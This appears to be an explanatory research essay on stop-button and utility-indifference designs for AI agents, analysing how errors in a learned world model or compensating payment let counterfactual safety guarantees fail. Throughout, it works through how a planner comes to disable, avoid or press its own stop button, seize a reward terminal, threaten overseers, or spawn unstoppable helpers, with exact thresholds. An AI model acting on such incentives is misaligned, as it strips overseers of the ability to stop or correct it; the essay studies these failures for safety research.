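# Counterfactual safety guarantees under a learned, imperfect world model

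## World models, hypothetical worlds and the guarantees built on them

A counterfactual guarantee is a safety claim about an artificial agent whose proof refers to a hypothetical world as well as the real one. The usual example is a stop button. An agent that earns its score by finishing a task loses score when someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the button first. Some designs remove that reason by having the agent plan in a modelled world where the button does nothing, then act on those plans in the real world, where it works. The proofs can be quite clean, but in practice a machine-learning system builds the modelled world from data and gets part of it wrong. It is not obvious how much of the proof still holds when that happens.

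Stop buttons matter more as agents carry out longer tasks on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes interruptibility among its principles, which means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Providing these controls is ordinary engineering, but preventing the agent from tampering with them is harder. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already called the kill switch itself "no technical challenge" and identified the difficulty as training an agent that does not learn to avoid being switched off.

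### An agent that plans

A warehouse with a delivery robot is always in some *state*, which includes where the robot and the people are and whether the stop button works. The robot takes an *action*, such as one step forward, and the state changes. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. A *reward* is a number that the designers assign to what happens. A reward that comes after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is at most 1, and a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) combines these in the standard form, the Markov decision process, in which the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

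Nearly everything about these guarantees depends on distinguishing two functions that describe how the state changes. The *true dynamics*, S, give the real probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. Nobody has S for an actual warehouse. The *learned model*, L, is the agent's approximation of S. A learning system produces L from a record of past steps, usually by adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the next states in the record. L serves as the agent's *world model*, the part that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. By that definition, a world model of a warehouse cannot be exact.

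To plan from the present state, the agent simulates candidate courses of action in L, adds up the discounted reward that L predicts for each, and picks the one with the highest total. This favours plans whose reward L overestimates, because the error moves them up the ranking. The Shanghai team therefore warn that a policy can be optimal in the learned model but unsafe in the environment, and that the gap between its predicted and real value can grow as the predicted future leaves the region that the data cover.

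Now the numbers, all of them constructed for illustration. The robot earns 10 on arrival, the direct route takes 10 steps, and the discount factor is 0.95 per step. With probability 0.3 a person presses the stop button on the way, which ends the run with nothing. The robot can disable the button first, at the cost of 2 extra steps. (Assume that nobody presses before it gets there.)

- Driving straight to the goal: 0.7 × 10 × 0.95¹⁰ = 4.19
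- Disabling the button first: 10 × 0.95¹² = 5.40

An ordinary planner disables the button because the reward counts a stopped run as a loss of 10, regardless of why the person pressed. This happens even though the model contains no error here and the robot has no drive to survive. The planner would also disable the button at a press probability well below 0.3. The detour's two extra steps reduce the value by 9.75 per cent, since 0.95² is 0.9025, so disabling the button gives a higher expected reward once the chance of a press rises above 9.75 per cent.

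The example closely resembles an earlier one in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. An agent crossing a grid may freeze on the way, but pressing a button off the direct path removes that risk. The agent that collects the most reward takes the detour to press it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version in which the chance of freezing is 50 per cent. The direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if the agent doesn't freeze, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. When the runs in which the agent freezes are counted, the detour has the higher average score.

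### A world edited on purpose

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes such agents with two diagrams, where earlier work used one. The paper focuses on hypothetical future systems with general, human-level ability, but the construction applies to any agent that plans with a model. The first diagram shows the *learning world*, where the agent acts and records its observations. For a deployed agent, this is the real world. The second shows the *planning world*, which the agent's computer builds anew at every time step from the current state, the learned model L and the reward function. The computer works out the best policy inside the planning world, and the agent uses that policy to choose its next action in the learning world.

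An ordinary planner's planning world is the best available projection of the real future. A counterfactual planner uses a planning world that the designer has deliberately made inaccurate through a *counterfactual edit*. In Holtman's first example, the planning world ends after N steps, although the agent will go on acting indefinitely. A scheme that yields a benefit only after step N has no value in that world, so the agent never deliberately starts one. His stop-button design uses a different edit, which removes the button's effect from the planning world.

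Holtman calls a learner *perfect* if, after some time, L equals S. He grants that this is trivial in some toy worlds but generally impossible in complex real ones, so he asks only for *reasonable learning*, meaning that after some time, L ≈ S with probability 1. Here ≈ means "good enough" by a standard that depends on the application, such as a minimum score on a benchmark that compares L with S.

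The condition does not specify how close L must be to S for a particular safety claim, or in which situations closeness matters most. Holtman points out that if the benchmark compares L and S only on steps the agent has already recorded, a lookup table that stores every recorded next state and ignores the action can get a perfect score. Such a table is useless for planning, which consists of comparing actions. His full condition therefore covers every combination of state and action, recorded or not. To get from the record to that wider condition, he relies on a preference for compact models and on random exploration, which together, he writes, will "usually" suffice. In the warehouse, the wider condition includes what happens after the robot has tampered with the button, and few operators will have let the robot do that often.

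### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The edited planning world is one of several things that go by this name. Holtman explains it with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the results. In the edited game, the red die has a six on every face. The edited model specifies how the agent is to compute, so the fact that real dice have other faces does not refute it. This makes the model harder to check, because a mismatch with reality is intended where the designer made the edit and is an error everywhere else.

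A second meaning is a causal forecast of what would follow if the agent did something else, very often nothing. The forecast averages over whatever the agent cannot know in advance. Safety designs that penalise side effects compare the results of an action with the predicted results of inaction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives a case where this comparison misleads. An agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing at any moment, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. The penalty fails even though the forecast is accurate, because inaction is a bad baseline here.

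The third meaning concerns an event that has already taken place. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates it with a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. Before the trip, the best forecast for each heading is an average over possible currents. Afterwards, the boat's final position reveals how far the current pushed it, and one can ask where the boat would have been on another heading *in the same current*. The answer separates a bad decision from bad luck. The Shanghai team first infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, then change the one decision and run the model forward with those circumstances held fixed. If a robot had grasped an object from another side, the object might have moved differently, but its weight would have been the same. Kim and colleagues build models for this purpose that take the observed step as an additional input. They liken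 an ordinary world model to generating and a counterfactual one to editing.

In the warehouse the three come apart like this:

| Meaning | Question about the robot | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited planning world | Which route is best if a press does nothing? | A calculation, given L; observation can test only the unedited parts of L |
| Predicted inaction | What happens over the next 10 steps if the robot stands still? | Letting it stand still, many times |
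| This very case | Someone stopped the robot this morning. Would they have done so had it taken the other aisle? | No rerun of this morning is possible, so some assumption about what stays fixed |

### Incentives and indifference

The robot has a *direct incentive* to disable its button, because the press itself changes the score. An agent has an *indirect incentive* to control something when doing so helps with another goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the older term *instrumental goal* for a goal that an agent pursues as a means to an end. In Holtman's example, an agent whose reward counts paperclips plans in a world where its stop button has no effect on it. The agent may still block the button, because threatening people gets more paperclips made and threats work better on people who cannot reach the button.

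Causal influence diagrams make this easier to see by drawing decisions, events and rewards as nodes, and influences as arrows. In the basic test, from *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a variable X responds as it would to some other decision while the rest of the situation stays the same. If the agent's utility changes, the agent can gain from controlling X, or lose from losing control of it. This kind of incentive requires a chain of arrows from a decision through X to a reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) also proves that if a diagram with a single decision has such a chain, at least one model that fits the diagram contains the incentive. The diagram alone can therefore rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. Direct and indirect incentives both run along such chains, so an edit that deletes the arrow from the button to the robot can still leave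 an incentive that runs through the arrow from the button to the people.

The edits aim for *indifference*, which means that the agent's expected score is the same whatever value the variable takes. Under Holtman's definition, an agent is indifferent to a variable if its expected score stays the same when any other mechanism replaces the one that sets the variable in the planning world. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise describes safe behaviour in the off-switch gridworld as indifference to interruption. An indifferent robot may still know all about the button and correctly expect someone to press it. Indifference also requires that the agent have no incentive either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that if being shut down counts as zero, an agent that expects any other return can gain by doing one or the other.

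Indifference strictly requires two expected values to be equal, and a model learned from data will seldom make them exactly equal. In practice, the button is protected because tampering takes extra steps, two in this example. The *margin* is the gap in estimated value between the safe action and the best unsafe one. Model error can reverse the choice only if it is larger than the margin.

### Two questions about failure

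Whether a safety mechanism fails gracefully and whether it fails silently are separate questions, though people often treat the two as opposites. A failure is *gradual* if harm rises in step with the error, and *abrupt* if behaviour stays the same up to some threshold and then changes at once. It is *visible* if any signal that the overseers watch changes before the harm is done, and *silent* if none does.

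A car can fail gradually or suddenly, and either can happen with or without warning. A tyre loses grip gradually as its tread wears down, and the driver can see the wear. A tyre also loses grip gradually as its rubber hardens with age, but its tread may look nearly new. A car running out of petrol drives normally until it stops, but the driver can see well in advance from the fuel gauge that the petrol is low. If the gauge is stuck at half full, the car stops just as suddenly and the driver has no warning.

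Planners tend to fail abruptly because they pick the highest-ranked option. Suppose the ordinary robot, with no edit, gradually raises its estimate of the chance of a button press. The direct route leads by 0.28 at 5 per cent and by 0.04 at 9 per cent, so the robot's behaviour doesn't change. At 10 per cent, it disables the button. An overseer who watches only the robot's routes sees no warning before then, but one who logs the values of both options sees the margin shrink well in advance. Whether this failure is silent therefore depends on what people monitor.

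A person inspecting the predictions themselves would miss some errors. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes "counterfactual collapse", in which a model predicts plausible-looking futures but fails to distinguish actions with different consequences. Each predicted future can look fine on its own, but the differences between them are wrong, and a planner uses those differences.

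### Oversight without a hypothetical world

The main alternative to using the edited world is *feedback-driven oversight*, which trains or corrects an agent based on judgments of what it actually did. These judgments come from an *evaluator*, which may be a person, a learned reward model or an automated test. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests a minimal version in the off-switch gridworld and four others. The agent is told the layout and how actions work, but nothing about safety, and must learn which behaviour is unsafe from experience and a one-bit danger signal. Feedback-driven oversight requires no proof about a hypothetical world, and it can keep correcting the agent as long as judgments are supplied, though the agent also learns its evaluators' mistakes. Because the judgments come after the act, a robot may already have disabled its stop button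 by the time it is corrected.

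## Checking a guarantee that rests on an edited planning world

Holtman builds his stop-button agent by adding one variable to the diagram of the learning world and leaving it out of the diagram of the planning world. The variable is the agent's operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop". The agent plans like any other counterfactual planner, but it carries out the chosen action only while the mode is "go". Once someone presses the button, the mode switches to "stop" for good, and the agent does nothing from then on. (A time limit and a limit on the agent's predicted score can also trip the switch.)

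The planning world has no operating mode. It has the same diagram an ordinary planner uses, and it is counterfactual only because the real world contains a switch that the planning world lacks. L may still correctly predict that a worker will press the button at step 6. But in the planning world the press doesn't stop the robot, so the robot gains nothing by preventing it.

In the constructed example, driving straight is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰ = 5.99 in the planning world and disabling the button first is worth 5.40, so the robot drives straight by a margin of 0.58. In the real warehouse, people still stop 30 per cent of its runs, so its average score there is 4.19. A robot that disabled the button would average 5.40, so the operators give up 1.21 per run to keep a working button.

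Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the agent in the real world. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function, and in its world the button is no obstacle. The real-world agent carries out whatever action the planning produces. Holtman therefore replies to the objection that a clever enough agent would notice that the button could keep it from getting its reward by saying that it treats the two agents as one. One can also describe the real-world agent as a reward-seeker, but only by inventing a reward function that gives 1 for every action that matches its policy and 0 for any other. Every possible behaviour is optimal under some reward function of that kind.

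### The input-terminal agent

People will often want to correct an agent without halting it, which a stop button can't do. Holtman's second design has a terminal through which they can replace the reward function while the agent runs. In his example, the owners want human happiness but cannot define it, so they start by rewarding the agent for the number of people smiling. When the agent discovers drugs that make people smile, the owners send a new reward function that doesn't count smiles caused by drugs.

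Without an edit, the terminal creates a far stronger incentive than the stop button does. Take an agent whose current reward function counts new paperclips, and give it two possible actions. It can make 10 paperclips now and leave the terminal alone, in which case the next step brings at most 10 more. Or it can make none now and enter a new reward function that pays 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the next step. An ordinary planner scores each future step with whatever function the terminal will hold at that step. Here are the totals over two steps, with the robot's discount factor of 0.95:

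| Action | Ordinary planner | Planner with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 + at most 9.5 | 10 + at most 9.5 |
| Enter the huge reward | 0 + 0.95 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0 + at most 9.5 |

The ordinary planner tries to get access to the terminal. It would do so even if it had to fight people for it and expected to win only 1 per cent of the time, because a hundredth of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is still 10⁹⁹⁹⁸.

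To remove this incentive, Holtman splits the state into the terminal signal and everything else. In the ordinary planning world, an arrow leads from each step's signal to that step's reward. He reroutes these arrows so that they all start from the *present* signal, which means that the reward function in force now scores the whole plan. The agent rebuilds its planning world at every step, so a new function takes effect soon after someone sends it. Until then the agent plans as though the current one would last forever. (An earlier design of his produced the same behaviour by adding compensating payments to the reward, which he finds harder to interpret.)

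### Why the rule holds for any learned model

Both designs rely on one graphical rule. If no chain of arrows leads from a decision through a variable to a reward, the planning agent is indifferent to that variable. *Agent Incentives* describes such a chain in a recommender system. The system picks posts, the posts affect a reader's opinion, the opinion affects clicks, and clicks are the reward, so the system may gain by changing the reader's opinion. In the edited terminal world, an arrow still leads from the agent's actions to the future signal, because the agent can still type, but no arrows lead from that signal to a reward.

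Holtman calls the rule almost a tautology, and reading the diagram as a program shows why. The program computes actions, states and signals step by step and adds up the rewards. It computes a value for the future terminal signal along the way, but no line that contributes to the total uses that value. Replacing the mechanism that produces the signal with any other therefore leaves the total unchanged.

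This argument doesn't depend on L, because the designer decides which arrows exist and L only determines the values passed along them. The corresponding theorem in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* likewise holds for any set of functions one could assign to a given diagram. It applies to diagrams with a single decision, though *Agent Incentives* points out that this decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

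The robot can therefore be badly wrong about its warehouse without gaining a reason to tamper. If L's estimate of the chance of a press is 0.9 when the true chance is 0.3, the direct route is still worth 5.99, because a press doesn't reduce its value in the planning world. If the goal is 20 steps away in L, the direct route is worth 3.59 and the detour 3.24, which is still the same 9.75 per cent less. Unlike this guarantee, guarantees about how well a planner performs normally get weaker as its model gets worse.

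The claim also covers only the agent's incentives concerning a variable that appears in the diagram. Indifference alone is easy to achieve. Holtman notes that deleting every reward from the planning world reliably produces it, but the agent then no longer pursues its goal. It is harder to cut the unwanted chains and still get useful behaviour in the real world.

### Incentives that survive the edit

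Holtman lists three ways his agent might still damage its own switch. It may have some other incentive to do so, an error in L may make a destructive plan look harmless, or a random exploratory action may hit the switch.

Other incentives can arise even if L is perfect. In Holtman's diagram, the terminal signal is only the digital input that reaches the agent's computer. The terminal's metal belongs to "everything else", and it lies on a path to reward because the agent can turn metal into paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to place the terminal far from the factory and keep a supply of scrap closer by, so that using the terminal's metal isn't worth the effort. But the designer can only arrange this in the real world, and depends on L to reproduce the arrangement in the planning world. If L omits the scrap pile, the terminal may again be the easiest metal to get.

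The agent's computer, which runs the switch's software, is exposed in a similar way. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to the computer as the reward. An accurate L will then predict that writing larger numbers into the computer's input registers also increases the reward. The agent has no reason to disable the switch deliberately, but it has little reason to avoid damaging it while rearranging the hardware.

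Holtman first caps the reward per step, at 5,000 in his example. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total reward from tampering then cannot exceed B = 5,000 / (1 − 0.95) = 100,000. He next surrounds the computer with alarm sensors and sets the penalty for a breach at 200 × B. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of evading the alarms has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200 × B, or 2B, twice the most it could gain. This protection depends on the accuracy of L. If the chance of detection under L is 0.4 per cent, the expected penalty drops to 0.8B and tampering may again have a positive expected return.

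Indirect incentives depend on L in the same way. The agent that blocks its button to make its threats more effective has to reach the button before the overseers do. Holtman argues that the agent loses its incentive to block the button if the overseers always get there first in the planning world. So this part of the agent's safety depends on L's estimate of how quickly people react.

The edit can even create an indirect incentive to avoid people who might press the button. The button does nothing in the planning world, so an accurate model will predict that people who press it then try something else. Holtman describes earlier simulations in which the people in the planning world of an input-terminal agent physically attack it because their terminal doesn't work. Suppose L predicts that a warehouse worker whose press has failed will step in front of the robot and delay it for 8 steps (again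 a constructed number). The direct route is then worth 5.99 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95⁸) = 5.38. A 12-step route through an empty aisle is worth 5.40, so the robot goes that way, where nobody is near enough to press the real button. This makes the button much less useful, even though the robot has not tampered with anything and L may be entirely right about how people behave.

An agent that builds a helper agent does so to score better in the planning world, where giving the helper a copy of the stop button has no value. Pressing the first agent's button then leaves the helper running. In 2021 Holtman described the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

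Errors in L add accidents to this list. Suppose L contains an 8-step shortcut, worth 6.63, but no information about the cable on the floor that connects the stop button. The robot takes the shortcut and cuts the cable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* counts an outcome as intentional only if it helps the agent achieve utility, so by that standard the robot did not disable its button intentionally. The path rule excludes only one kind of deliberate tampering, so it does not cover the cut cable. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably bring such risks to zero, and recommends several redundant layers of protection.

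### Models that ignore the action

The planning world's diagram has an arrow from each action to the next state, but a learned model may make little use of it. Holtman considers a model that includes a picture of the agent's own computer, built from observation or from design documents on the internet. Such a model could base its predictions on what the pictured computer would do rather than on the action the planner is trying out. The pictured computer's choice nearly always matches the recorded action, because the real computer chose that action. The model therefore fits past data very well, like the lookup table described earlier, even though it predicts the same outcome for every plan.

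In 2021 this was a thought experiment about future systems, but present-day world models show a milder version of it. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AnyGoal* that if the training data come from an expert who nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a model can predict the next state from the current one without using the action. To test for this, they held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others and measured how much the model's output changed. In four simulated environments, it changed less in states where the expert's goal largely determined the action, as in a block-pushing task where the expert normally heads for the block first. They caution that low sensitivity to the action does not necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

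The training method can also let a model ignore its action input. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the model learns to match a target computed from the recorded trajectory. That trajectory already contains the action's effect, so the model doesn't need the action input to match the target.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measured how training data affects a world model. They took a published model for robot control and retrained only the part that predicts the next state, once on 100,000 interactions from expert runs and once on the same number from expert runs with random noise added to the actions. They then nudged a single action and compared the predicted change over the next five steps with the true one. The two versions predicted states about equally well, but the one trained with noise was better at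 predicting the effect of the nudge, by about 16 per cent in one task and about 48 per cent in the other. These are early results from two simulated tasks, and neither involves a stop button. Still, they suggest that low prediction error is not enough to show that a planning world predicts the effects of actions well.

A stop button produces about the worst data of this kind that one could ask for. After a press, Holtman's agent does nothing for the rest of the run. In the record, then, a pressed button always comes with the action "do nothing", and the robot always stands still. Two explanations fit these data equally well:

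- The robot stands still because it is doing nothing.
- The robot stands still because the button is down.

Which of these L has learned matters in the planning world but not in the real warehouse, because the robot keeps choosing actions after a press only in the planning world. If L has learned that a pressed button holds the robot in place, a press still stops the robot there, even though the designer has removed the switch. This is a *remaining dependence*, a link that the edit was meant to remove but that the learned model still contains in another form.

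Holtman's preference for compact models helps somewhat here. The robot has also stood still when it did nothing for other reasons, such as waiting for a lift, and the rule "no action, no movement" covers both cases. A learner that favours short explanations can reasonably be expected to learn this rule, but this isn't certain, because a model that mixes both explanations fits the record just as well. Holtman also relies on random exploration, but it cannot resolve the question in normal service, because a robot that makes random moves after a press does not have a working stop button.

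The input terminal has the same weakness. The designer separates the signal from the rest of the world, but the rest of the world includes the terminal's screen, which may display the same reward function. In the record, paperclip output changed whenever the screen did, because the agent had started to work towards a new reward. A model that attributes the change to the screen contains a path from typing, through the screen, to paperclips. The diagram doesn't show this path, because all of it lies inside the box for the rest of the world. The agent therefore has a reason to tamper with the terminal, even though the theorem about the signal remains true.

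### The robot's threshold

Let q be the probability, according to L, that a press in the planning world still stops the robot, so q is 0 if the edit is perfect and 1 if it fails completely. The chance of a press is 0.3, as before. Driving straight is worth 5.99 × (1 − 0.3q), and disabling the button is worth 5.40 whatever q is. The two are equal when 0.3q = 0.0975, or q = 0.325.

| q | Driving straight | Lead over disabling the button | Real presses that work |
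|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 0.58 | all |
| 0.1 | 5.81 | 0.40 | all |
| 0.2 | 5.63 | 0.22 | all |
| 0.3 | 5.45 | 0.04 | all |
| 0.35 | 5.36 | −0.04 | none |
| 1 | 4.19 | −1.21 | none |

The robot takes the same route and obeys every button press up to q = 0.325, so a test drive at q = 0.3 looks exactly like one at q = 0. Just above that threshold, it disables the button on every run.

More generally, if tampering takes k extra steps and L assigns probability p to a press, the threshold is (1 − γᵏ) / p. With p at 0.6, it falls to about 0.16. With p below 0.0975, it rises above 1, so even a completely failed edit would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. The edit therefore has to be most accurate where people use the button most. The threshold also depends on how long tampering takes. It rises to 0.75 for a button that takes 5 extra steps to disable and falls to zero for one that takes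 none, in which case any remaining dependence is enough to make the robot disable the button.

### The deleted-node dispute

Holtman presented these designs from *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) as a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, where the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes commented on a problem very close to remaining dependence. He expected an advanced agent to learn its world model from scratch, as something like an enormous network of linked concepts, and to keep revising it. Blocking the node for "I get turned off" would be easy if the designer knew which one it was, but Byrnes did not see how to find it reliably. The system might also reinvent the node after someone deleted it, or represent the same idea in several unconnected ways, all of which the designer would have to find.

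Holtman answered that his method does not involve searching for a node. The programmer writes only the planning world's large-scale diagram by hand, and L fills in what happens inside each state. The diagram already ensures that the planned agent keeps acting after the button is pressed, so nobody has to find the button inside L. Some months later, Byrnes asked how a designer could make the system use the concepts supplied by hand without also building its own versions. Holtman replied that his diagrams have a few nodes, each standing for a big chunk of the world, and that the edits work even if nobody can decode the learned functions inside them.

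This is a convincing answer to the point about deletion, because Holtman's edit changes the wiring outside L and so works even on a completely opaque model. It is less convincing about reinvention. Asked whether a copy of the switch might turn up inside L, Holtman said he did not expect one from a good learning system, because it would take specific and large mistakes. He gave examples of such mistakes. In one, L predicts that a press will set off explosives that destroy the agent's factory. In another, L bases half of each prediction on the planned action and half on what a learned model of the agent's own computer would do. After a press, the modeled computer does nothing, so L predicts that only about half of the agent's moves will be carried out. Holtman agrees that the agent would then have an incentive to prevent presses.

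The size of such mistakes depends on where one measures them. A model with q = 0.4 is badly wrong about a robot that keeps driving after a press, but the record contains no such robot, so the learner may incur no penalty for the error. Holtman is also more cautious in his paper than in his comment. He writes that, for agents that see only part of their surroundings, his standard for a reasonable model does not prevent knowledge of the agent's own computer from appearing in L, and that whether it appears depends on the details of the learning system.

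His reply also assumes that the button works by changing which actions the agent's computer sends out. If the button instead cuts power to the motors, as many industrial emergency stops do, then a pressed button holds the robot in place whatever action its computer sends. That fact is part of the true dynamics S, so a *perfect* learner would arrive at q = 1 and the robot would disable the button. To prevent this, the designer would have to change L itself, which again requires finding the node that Byrnes could not see how to find.

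With the software button, an operator can at least estimate q without inspecting the model's internals. The operator gives L a state in which the button is down, supplies the action "forward", and checks how often L predicts that the robot stays put. This needs no record of such an event, because under the edit the correct prediction is that the robot moves as if nobody had pressed the button. The operator does need to be able to read the robot's position from the predicted state and to construct a state that L registers as a press. The test also covers only the ways of being stopped that the operator thinks to try, so a model that has separately learned to predict a halt when a worker shouts could pass.

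## Checking a guarantee that compares two predicted futures

Holtman's stop-button edit removes something from the planning world. Other designs change only the reward. The agent predicts one future with a certain event and one without it, and the difference between them is used to calculate its reward. For example, designers might add back the reward a robot loses when it is stopped, or subtract reward for damage that would not have happened if it had stood still. At most one of the two futures happens, so these guarantees are counterfactual too. Whether they still hold when L is faulty depends on how its errors affect the difference.

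### Paying an agent for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong proposed the basic idea, *utility indifference*, in 2010. As *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains it, an agent that shuts down should receive the reward it would have expected, by its own estimate, from continuing. In the constructed example, the delivery robot initially values an uninterrupted run at 5.99, so it receives a reward of 5.99 if the button is pressed. Driving straight is then worth 5.99 regardless of how likely a press is. The detour to disable the button is still worth 5.40, so the robot prefers driving straight by 0.58, the same margin as under Holtman's edit.

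Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the general formula for replacing a reward function R with another one, R′. At the moment of the change, the agent receives a one-off *corrective reward*:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

V\*(R) is the highest reward the agent could still have expected under the old function, R, and V(R′) is the reward it expects under the new one, R′. C is the difference, V\*(R) − V(R′). After the change the agent expects V(R′) + C, which equals V\*(R), so the change neither raises nor lowers its expected reward. Such an agent provably acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ afterwards. With a stop button, R′ is always zero, so C equals V\*(R).

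Their own example is a robot at a concert. At the door it is meant to give wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and it is penalised if a human check finds a mistake. Later it earns reward at the bar for serving anyone with a wristband. People check only 1 per cent of guests. Sorting guests by their looks earns the robot about 0.50 per guest, and giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so it gives everyone a wristband. If the designers instead switch the robot from a door reward to a bar reward and add C, C cancels whatever the extra wristbands would have earned at the bar, and the robot goes back to judging guests by their looks.

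Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term *corrigibility* in 2015 for an agent that doesn't resist authorised changes to its goals, required that a stop button give the agent no incentive to prevent or cause a press. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows in a simulation how this incentive depends on the reward available after the press. An agent runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button, after which petrol cars reduce its reward and only electric cars increase it. It can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven reward values for each electric car built after the press. At 2 the agent doesn't lobby, at 1.5 it lobbies to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbies to bring the press forward.

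A designer who fixes this value in advance has to get it exactly right. If people choose it when they press the button, the agent can lobby them to change their choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of programming the agent to calculate the value itself when the button is pressed.

### One model or two

Suppose L predicts that the goal is 18 steps away when it is really 10. The estimated value of an uninterrupted run is then 3.97. If the same L is used to calculate the payment, the estimated value of a stop is also 3.97. Only a difference between these values could give the robot a reason to touch the button, and there is none because both are wrong by the same amount.

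Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, proves this for an agent whose reward function people can replace through a terminal. The proof holds for any transition probabilities and uses induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every value is zero. If the payments balance for n steps, then at n + 1 steps the payment adds the value of the present state under the old function and subtracts its value under the new one. Neither value depends on the agent's next action, so they can't change which action ranks first. The agent therefore always picks the action it would pick if its current reward function would never change.

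Holtman then replaces the true probabilities with a learned model, which supplies every value in the calculation. The guarantee holds inside the learned model as soon as the agent is switched on, even if L starts out as a random function and the agent may still be useless at everything else. The guarantee therefore requires the model to be consistent but not accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke briefly make the same point, saying that where the agent's estimate of the world differs from the true one, the designer must do all the calculations in the agent's estimate.

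The guarantee can fail even when the payment is correct. Suppose the engineers measure the warehouse, find that the goal is 10 steps away, and build in the correct payment of 5.99. If the robot's L wrongly puts the goal 18 steps away, arriving is worth 3.97 to the robot. A stop now is then worth 51 per cent more than arriving, so the robot presses its own button. The guarantee fails because the payment is based on the measured distance, while the value of arriving is based on L.

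Few engineers would hard-code a payment, but two estimators can arise in more ordinary ways. A designer may plan with one network and calculate payments with a smaller, faster one. An agent may also learn values directly, without a model that predicts next states. Holtman considers Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each combination of state and action, and thinks it unlikely that such an agent, starting from random values, would satisfy his property exactly. Nothing forces the separately learned values to agree. Even a single model can give inconsistent estimates if the designer uses it to look different distances ahead. If the robot plans 12 steps ahead but calculates its payment by looking only 8 steps ahead, the payment calculation never reaches the goal, and the robot expects no payment for being stopped. Holtman's proof avoids this by using the same number of steps for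 both calculations.

### How far off the payment can be

Any disagreement between the two estimators remains in the reward as an incentive. Say the compensating reward is too high by a fraction e, or too low if e is negative. People press the button on 30 per cent of runs, so driving straight is worth 5.99 × (1 + 0.3e). Disabling the button is worth 5.40, as before. The robot can also press the button itself, which takes one step and is worth 0.95 × 5.99 × (1 + e).

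| Payment | Driving straight | Disabling the button | Pressing it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% too low | 5.27 | 5.40 | 3.41 | disables it |
| 30% too low | 5.45 | 5.40 | 3.98 | drives straight |
| exact | 5.99 | 5.40 | 5.69 | drives straight |
| 5% too high | 6.08 | 5.40 | 5.97 | drives straight |
| 10% too high | 6.17 | 5.40 | 6.26 | presses it |

The robot disables the button if the payment is more than 32.5 per cent too low and presses it if the payment is more than 7.7 per cent too high. The lower limit equals the threshold for a remaining dependence because L counts a press as a partial loss in both cases. The upper limit has no counterpart for a remaining dependence, because a failed edit can only make the button look worse than it should, whereas a payment can also make it look better.

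The estimator that sets the payment can place the goal up to 7 steps too far away without causing harm, but at 8 steps too far the robot disables the button. It can place the goal only one step too near without causing harm, and at two steps too near the robot stops itself.

In general, the lower limit is an underpayment of (1 − γᵏ) / p if tampering takes k extra steps, the same as for a remaining dependence. The upper limit is an overpayment of (1 − γᵐ) / (γᵐ − p) if the robot needs m extra steps to press its own button. As p, the chance that people press the button, rises, a smaller underpayment makes tampering worthwhile, but it takes a larger overpayment to make the robot press. When people press on 60 per cent of runs, the limits are 16 per cent too low and 14 per cent too high. When they press on 5 per cent, no underpayment makes tampering worthwhile, but an overpayment of 5.6 per cent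 makes the robot press, because people press so rarely that it can only collect the overpayment by pressing the button itself.

A payment that is right on average isn't enough either, because the robot chooses where it gets stopped. Suppose the payment is exact everywhere except in one aisle, and that going there and pressing the button takes three extra steps in all. An overpayment of 17 per cent in that aisle is enough to draw the robot there on every run, because the planner tends to choose plans whose value it overestimates, including plans to get itself stopped.

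### What an exact payment leaves behind

Some problems remain even when the model is perfect and C is exact. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting C from its own program, so it has no incentive to preserve the safety mechanism. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V(R′), so that the agent loses a little if it deletes the term. This deliberately makes C slightly too large, and the limits above show how small the excess would have to be.

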